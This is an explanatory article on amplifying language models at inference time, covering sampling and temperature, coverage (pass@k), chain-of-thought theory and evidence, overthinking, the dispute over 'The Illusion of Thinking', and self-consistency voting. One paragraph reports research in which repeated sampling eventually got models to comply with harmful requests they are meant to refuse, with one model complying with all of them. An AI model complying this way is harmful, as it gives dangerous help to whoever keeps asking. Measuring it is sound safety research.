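# Amplifying language models with search, self-consistency, tools and game-style scoring

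## What it means to amplify a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Amplification means getting better results from the model by using more computation or outside help when it answers. Examples include letting the model write out its working, asking it the same question a hundred times, and running the code it writes and sending back the error messages. Researchers also use the term test-time scaling, which the survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) defines as extra computation during inference, the stage at which a model answers, with no change to the weights. The model being amplified is the base model, and the computation it uses while answering is inference compute, which people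 usually count in tokens or dollars.

### How a model produces text

Tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a stop token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product of many small probabilities:

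p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The software usually samples the next token, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule that a token with score s has probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the model's own probabilities are unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at that setting, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. As τ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

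Even when the chance of departing from the most probable token is small at each position, it adds up over a long answer. If that token had a 99% chance at each of 500 positions, fewer than one attempt in 150 would contain it at every position. Each departure also changes the text that later tokens depend on, so one attempt at a maths problem may set up the right equation while another makes a mistake in its second line.

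Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 0 to a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because the load on the server varied. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. When Thinking Machines kept the order of addition the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

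Welleck and colleagues collect reasons to doubt that a model's most probable answer is its best one. If it isn't, even a thorough search for that answer won't make other methods unnecessary. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is far from typical. Similarly, when researchers searched translation models exhaustively for their most probable output, they often got an empty string. The probability a model assigns to a text helps in judging the text's quality, but it isn't enough on its own.

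### Four problems and one percentage

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so its ability to solve the problem is a probability. If an exam has four problems that a model solves with probability 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0 per attempt, and the model answers each once, its expected score is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 + 0) / 4 = 0.3375, or about 34%. This is the model's single-answer level, which papers call pass@1.

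The average doesn't show how many problems a model can solve with repeated attempts. A model with a 34% chance on each of the four problems would have the same single-answer level as the original model, but with enough attempts it would eventually solve all four. Coverage, or pass@k, captures this difference by measuring the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. On the four-problem exam, the original model's coverage approaches 75% as k grows, because it never solves the last problem.

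A success rate of exactly zero is an idealisation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A run of 128 failures is also consistent with a success rate of about 2%. In practice, "zero" has to mean no success within a number of attempts that someone would pay for.

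### Better than what?

A system that performs "above the base model's level" may outperform the pretrained model, the same model answering once, or the people whose writing the model learned from. People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Many papers use "base model" in a narrower sense, to mean only this pretrained model. Post-training then adjusts the weights, largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

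In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with reinforcement learning that rewarded its reasoning only for correct final answers. The model scored 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination at the start of this training. By the end, it scored 77.9% with one answer per problem. Self-consistency, which means answering each problem several times and using the most frequent final answer, raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor.

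Only the last step, from 77.9% to 86.7%, is amplification, because it is the only step in which the weights stayed the same. Supporting a claim of amplification requires comparing a single answer with the amplified procedure, using the same weights and problems, and reporting how much compute each used.

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is harder to interpret, because training might have added an ability or only made rare successes common. If reinforcement learning raised the success rates on the four-problem exam from 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0 to 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the single-answer level would go from 34% to 62%, but the model could still solve only the same three problems. To find out which happened, one has to give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem and measure its coverage.

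Yue and colleagues did this for several families of models. The models with reinforcement learning did better at k = 1, but the pretrained models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model of 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its reinforcement-learned counterpart at 128 attempts. Because a wrong argument can end in the right number, the researchers also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on a set of school-level word problems. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of the pretrained model's 25 such problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small pretrained model got wrong with greedy decoding and right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 sampled attempts at each, the pretrained model solved all 29, and a single sampled attempt succeeded 23.5% of the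 time.

There is evidence against treating this as a general law. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights fully solved none of the problems in one specially built family within 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. (The model had already had some post-training before this, so the comparison is not with a pretrained model.) The stages probably matter, because this type of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and has nothing to reinforce if they all fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives a little guidance on a few borderline problems until some attempts succeed. Coverage at 256 attempts then improved more consistently than under ordinary reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly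 makes reachable answers more frequent, and that training designed for problems where every attempt fails can do more.

Comparing a model with people requires controlling its training data, or at least knowing how good the best contributor was. Beating the average competitor in a mathematics exam is weak evidence that a model has surpassed the people it learned from, since the training text includes work by people far better than average. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled the data by training small models only on records of chess games and excluding players rated above a chosen level. They measured strength with a relative of the Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses in pairwise contests. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means the stronger side should take about three quarters of the points.) Models trained only on games by players rated up to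 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to 0.

This works because of the low sampling temperature. At τ = 1, a perfect imitator plays like a random member of the crowd, so its average result can't be better than the best member's. At low temperature, the model plays the move that the crowd as a whole favors most. This amounts to a majority vote, in which one player's odd blunder is outvoted. The effect depends on the players making different mistakes. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data.

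*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more routes. A model can learn to follow whichever contributor knows the subject, if people write more about what they know than about what they get wrong. It can also combine facts even when no single contributor knew all of them. The paper tests the voting route with invented facts and simulated experts. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The assumption of independent errors is generous, because real people share misconceptions.

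So a model can outdo its human sources while answering only once, without amplification. The most direct evidence that a model has outdone them is a checked solution to a problem nobody had solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026) reports one such solution, a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow that some 10,000 OpenAI agents found in 88 hours. Even a solution like this doesn't show how much of the achievement came from the model and how much from the amplification.

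### Where the extra computation goes

Some of the extra computation can go into length, where the model writes intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought) or writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. Some can go into width, meaning many separate attempts at the same question. Both draw on the same budget. By the accounting of Welleck and colleagues, if one answer takes T tokens, an answer followed by three rounds of self-criticism and revision takes 7T, and eight separate attempts take 8T, not counting any scoring. Tree search combines length and width by exploring several continuations of a partial solution and extending the promising ones, as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, did with moves.

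A system can also use computation to check the model's output, and it can get help from outside the model, such as from a calculator, a search engine or a second model. The harness is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements into tools, prompting, scaffolding (roughly, the harness), choice among solutions, and better data for further training. These categories cover more than amplification, because further training changes the model's weights, as do some of the other improvements when a model needs extra training to use a tool.

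### Candidates, and information about them

All of these methods need candidate answers and information about which ones are good. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* represents k attempts as a set S = {s₁, …, sₖ} and uses a selection rule V to return one of them, s* = V(S).

Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at each problem of the four-problem exam. On each of the first three problems, at least one attempt is almost certain to be correct. If the selection rule picks at random, the expected score is still 34%, the same as for a single attempt, so the other 99 add nothing. If the rule picks a correct answer whenever there is one, the score is about 75%. Where the score falls between those two figures depends on the quality of the information used to select an answer.

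| Method | Source of candidates | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | successive steps of one attempt | later steps, which can expose earlier errors |
| Self-consistency | separate attempts | agreement among final answers |
| Best-of-N (keep the highest-scoring of N) | separate attempts | a verifier's scores |
| Revision | successive drafts | criticism, error messages |
| Tree search | alternative next steps | scores for partial solutions |

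A verifier is anything that scores or accepts a candidate answer. Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so the only remaining doubt is whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it reliably checks that input but no others. A reward model is a model trained to score answers, or single steps of an answer, and it makes mistakes. Welleck and colleagues warn that picking the highest-scoring of many candidates can select an answer that the reward model overrates. Where no absolute score makes sense, one can compare candidates in pairs and use Elo ratings to turn the results into a ranking.

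The information can even come from the base model, because spotting an error is often easier than avoiding one. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics step by step, models were better at catching mistakes than at writing solutions free of them.

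No verifier helps with the fourth problem, because there is no correct answer to select. It might help to change the probabilities themselves by having the model break the problem into manageable steps in a longer chain of thought, look up a theorem, or pass a calculation to a program. If one of these raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.05, the fourth problem becomes like the third, and more attempts and better checking become worthwhile.

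## Writing out intermediate steps

A chain of thought can let a model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't because of how language models compute. Almost all of them are transformers, neural networks that run the text through a fixed stack of layers to choose each token. Each layer can use all the earlier text at once, so a single pass does a lot of work in parallel. But each layer needs the output of the one below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in one pass. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

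Writing tokens gets around this limit. Each new token joins the input, and the next pass starts from the bottom layer. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it makes 1,000 passes in sequence, and each can use what the earlier ones produced.

### Following the cups

Suppose someone hides a ball under cup A in a row of five cups and then swaps the cups around:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
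|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |

The ball ends up in fourth place. A model that writes out every row only has to apply one swap at a time to the row it has just written. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in one pass. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the number of layers doesn't. (If the question were only how many swaps there had been, one pass could handle a long list, because counting doesn't depend on the order.)

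In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, the transformers solved the task well. Part of the gain might have come from the extra training data that the steps provide, so the researchers also trained transformers to predict the intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. These did much worse than those that wrote their steps, especially when they had few layers.

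He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many rearrangements a transformer can follow in a single pass on a similar task with 60 possible answers. Transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about the first 8, 30 and 110, respectively. Transformers that wrote down each intermediate result were right every time on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler or random tokens before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

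### How much the steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute when the number of steps it writes grows at different rates with the input length n.

| Steps written | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | Little more; finding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links probably stays out of reach |
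| About n | Any process with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, including the cups |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

Some of the limits rest on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, and the constructions use a slightly idealised transformer. Any calculation can be broken into AND, OR and NOT operations, and a related result from Li and colleagues is that a transformer can carry out T of these by writing T tokens. Each token records the result of one operation, and later passes look up the results they need. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

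These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. He and colleagues described their 60-answer task in words, as an object turning through a series of rotations, and gave it to Qwen3-32B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. For longer sequences it never got above 7.5%. Without the chain it scored at most 3%, so the written steps helped, but the model made too many mistakes carrying them out.

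### From scratchpads to reasoning models

People noticed that writing out steps helped language models before anyone had a theory of why. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists posts from 2020 by users of OpenAI's GPT-3 who got better answers by having the model talk through a problem. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate computations in a "scratchpad". In 2022, Wei and colleagues popularised the term "chain of thought" with a method that worked without further training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, which raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 18% to 57% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues found that even adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped.

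Wei and colleagues also had the model write only dots, one for each token a solution would need. It did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues' theory explains why the dots didn't help. They give the model more room to compute, but they don't carry results from one pass to the next.

Developers then began training models to reason at length. OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. These reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again.

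### Accuracy against length

One way to find out what the extra tokens contribute is to cut the chain short and force an answer. He and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| Share of the chain kept | Problems answered correctly | Problems whose answer already appears in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
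| 75% | 60% | 68% |

Without a chain, the model solved none of the problems. The last two columns rise together, which suggests that the model usually succeeds only once it has written the answer down. So the curve shows when a full-length chain reaches its answer. A model told from the start to be brief might do better with the same number of tokens.

On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, He and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. More generally, recent models solve more problems without written steps than earlier models did, which raises the single-answer level.

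When the token budget is very small, preparatory steps can use it up. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, asked GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports, in a single call or with planning and checking added. With a budget of 1,000 tokens (counting input tokens at a discount), the single call got 18% right, while the version with planning and checking got almost none right because planning left no room for an answer. At 1,500 tokens, the version with planning and checking did better, with 24% right against 20.6%. Both versions kept improving up to 42,000 tokens, but larger budgets also let them read more of the reports, so the improvement may not be due to longer reasoning alone.

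### When longer reasoning hurts

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it keeps reasoning to no benefit. Sometimes this only wastes tokens, but it can also lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to demonstrate this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One of their prompts mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the prompt contained irrelevant computer code instead of probabilities. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the probability version, and it improved on the code version when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

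It isn't always clear that length causes the errors. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues asked for more or less reasoning. In another, they let the model choose how long to reason, collected five attempts at each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, but there was no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. On logic-grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did better when asked to reason for longer, even though its longer attempts did worse than its shorter ones when it chose the length itself. A confused model probably writes more, so some of the decline reflects confusion that would have been there anyway. The fruit-counting result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that length causes errors, because it appeared in both set-ups.

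Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, and found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests. The effect of longer reasoning also depends on training. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound recordings got much worse with longer reasoning. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised overthinking, its accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

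In extreme cases, the model gets stuck. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows a 32-billion-parameter model working on an unusual version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and repeatedly writing the same sentence about why the task is impossible.

### One long chain or several short ones

The same budget could produce one long chain or several short attempts. Short attempts can't build on one another, so they help only if each has a reasonable chance of success. If a short attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of eight will be right 83% of the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, that falls to 8%, which a single long chain can beat without being very reliable.

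Researchers at Apple made this comparison at equal token budgets. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, the model from which DeepSeek built it. On MATH-500, the short answers reached about the same coverage as the long ones. Long reasoning was ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 one. That might be because the problems were harder, or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. (Human competitors did better in 2025 than in 2024, which favours the second explanation.)

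Results were clearer on puzzles of adjustable size. Short answers did as well as long reasoning or better on the easiest puzzles, long reasoning did better at medium difficulty, and neither solved the hardest. Coverage overstates how well the short attempts did, because it assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer among many. Long reasoning still did better at medium difficulty, so its advantage there is probably real. The DeepSeek comparison is less controlled than the Claude one, since R1 and V3 have different weights.

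Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning also varied with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, it often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the right solution late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early mistake and spent the rest of its tokens on it.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Apple paper became famous for the models' failure on its hardest puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Shojaee and colleagues had a program check every move. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks and soon solved nothing. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty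 of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments for the models' failures. Lawsen correctly pointed out that one puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models were given zero for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space, and quoted one model's statement that it was doing so. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small.

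The argument about length is weaker. The solution for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, and the models could write 64,000. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and pointed out that the first wrong move with 8 disks came at around move 40 of 255. If a model had only been cutting its answer short to save space, the moves it did write would have been correct. Writing the program is also a different task, because it shows that a model can reproduce the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that it can follow the method for hundreds of moves.

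Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 8 disks or more, even when they removed the length obstacle by asking for only a few moves at a time. But it reliably solved river crossings with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. So Lawsen was right about the river crossing, and Apple was largely right that the Tower of Hanoi failures were real.

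Later models still hit such limits when they work without tools, though often at greater difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. In Dominosa, where the player works out how a set of dominoes fits a grid of numbers, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles at the third level, using about 40,000 tokens on each, and none at the hardest, using about 22,000 on each. This looks like the drop in effort that Apple reported, but it didn't happen in every puzzle. In Keen, an arithmetic puzzle, GPT-5 used more tokens at the hardest level than at any easier one and still solved none. In Solo, a form of sudoku, it solved four of the five puzzles at the hardest level.

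In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found sharp drops in performance across nine puzzles for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a model following a real method should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests shallow pattern matching. That doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi. If a model follows the right method and gets each move right with probability p, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves, a formula that also appears in their paper. With p = 0.999, it would succeed 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12.

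Occasional slips can't be the whole explanation, however. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. But in Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Reducing the errors at each step still helps a lot. Researchers have had models complete more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake by using voting to choose each move, a method covered in the next section.

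## Drawing many answers and taking a vote

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Coverage is the average of this quantity over the problems in a test. On the four-problem exam, where the success rates are 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0, coverage is 34% with one attempt per problem, 60% with ten and just under 75% with a hundred. The third problem accounts for almost all the growth after the tenth attempt, because its chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 99%.

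The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Putting the exam's average success rate, 0.3375, into the formula instead would predict 98% coverage after ten attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this shortcut overestimates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw a pool of N attempts and count the correct ones, c. Using c/N in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that write code, is the share of all possible groups of k attempts from the pool that contain at least one correct attempt:

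1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of N. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct attempt. The estimate is therefore 78%, whereas the shortcut gives 67%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many pools equals the true coverage.

### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used this estimator to measure coverage over up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models are old by now, but later work still builds on the results. The best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported problems from real software projects, with tests to check each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt.

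The 56% figure includes every problem for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests yet, so 56% is an upper limit on the share of bugs they could expect to fix. About 11% of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same code, but leaving those problems out made little difference.

Weak models gained even more in relative terms. A model with 2 billion weights solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On competition mathematics, a model with 160 million weights went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of the second gain is probably luck, because a mathematics problem counts as solved if the final answer matches, and 10,000 guesses will include many small whole numbers.

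To see how much luck matters, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought in which a stronger model, with 8 billion weights, had reached the right answer to a grade-school problem. More than 90% were sound. Of the 15 chains for problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

### Why coverage grows so slowly

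On any one problem, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Across a whole benchmark, Brown and colleagues saw slower progress. The negative logarithm of coverage often followed a power law, a·k⁻ᵇ, where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. (When coverage is high, its negative logarithm is roughly the share of problems still unsolved.)

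Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k, so the shape of the benchmark's curve depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), and ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems. Real benchmarks can have many more problems with success rates close to zero. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, the unsolved share falls as a power law, roughly k⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only about halve the unsolved share.

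Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse, where "success" meant getting a model to comply. Each problem or request followed its own exponential curve, and the averages followed power laws for all but one model, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. That model had no tail of very hard requests, and its average improved faster than any power law.

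The explanation also gives a way to forecast coverage with less computation. One can estimate the distribution of single-attempt success rates across problems and calculate the coverage curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with extending the curve. However, no such forecast can distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from zero. If some problems have a rate of zero, the curve levels off below 100%, as it does at 75% on the four-problem exam; otherwise it approaches 100%.

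### Self-consistency

Coverage gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the pool, but a user needs one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed choosing it by vote:

1. Ask the model to write a chain of thought before its answer.
2. Sample m responses at a moderate temperature, such as 0.7, so that the reasoning varies.
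3. Take the final answer aᵢ from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer a that occurs most often.

In symbols, the result is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The winner doesn't need a majority, so an answer with 40% of the votes wins if no other has more than 15%.

The method relies on there being many sound ways to reach the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM on grade-school mathematics problems to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single greedy answer. A much weaker model with 20 billion weights rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems.

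Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses that the model rated as more probable. With probabilities adjusted for response length, this weighted vote scored 74.1%, about the same as a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong responses similar probabilities. Agreement among answers therefore provided information that the individual probabilities did not.

Voting needs answers that can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two correct essays or programs rarely match word for word, so voting on them requires some other way to decide when they agree.

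### What the vote converges to

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

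With more than two options, the vote converges to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast this happens. If there are A possible answers and the most common one leads the next by a margin γ in probability, then K votes return the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

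Suppose the right answer to the exam's second problem has probability 0.4 and four wrong answers have 0.15 each. The margin is 0.25, so the formula guarantees that a vote over 200 samples is correct at least 99% of the time. This bound is cautious, and 50 samples are already enough for a correct vote more than 95% of the time. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many.

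Now suppose that the third problem has a popular wrong answer:

| Problem | Chance of the right answer | Chance of the commonest wrong answer | Coverage in the long run | Vote in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 34% | | 75% | 50% |

Voting raises the score from 34% to 50% but can't reach the 75% coverage. It also eliminates the 5% chance of success that a single attempt had on the third problem. If all the wrong attempts at the second problem gave the same answer, that answer would get 60% of the votes, and the long-run score from voting would fall to 25%, below the 34% from a single attempt.

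Brown and colleagues' data show the same split. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-weight model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over that range, the best improvement from voting or from choosing by a reward model's scores was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick put the point where voting settles at a few dozen samples. (Selection by a reward model has its own problem: as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, an imperfect scorer can do worse as candidates accumulate.)

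*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on a benchmark of hard science questions. For small models from two families, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the problems. The average score didn't necessarily fall, since a rise from 50% to 100% on one problem outweighs drops from 5% to 0% on three others. Still, the result shows that taking more samples and voting isn't a safe default on questions that are too hard for the model.

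*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that drawing fewer samples doesn't fix this, because they still come from a distribution whose most common answer is wrong. It recommends deciding for each question whether to vote, and reports better results than from always voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two rules for this that need little compute, and neither prevented the harm. A reliable rule would have to detect when the model's most common answer is wrong, which is most of the original problem.

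Test results often lack the information needed to show any of this. If 4 of 10 attempts are right, the vote succeeds when the six wrong answers all differ and fails when five of them match. These two cases look the same in a log that records only "right" or "wrong", as *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) stresses. If the log also records how many times each answer appeared, the paper's method computes the exact average accuracy of a vote over all groups of a given size drawn from the recorded attempts, much as the coverage estimator does for coverage.

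### Different prompts and different models

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't help in a mathematics competition for AI systems. The strategies were meant to make the voters less likely to repeat the same mistakes.

The paper uses a formula from survey statistics to explain the problem. If the errors of N attempts have an average correlation ρ, the attempts are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones.

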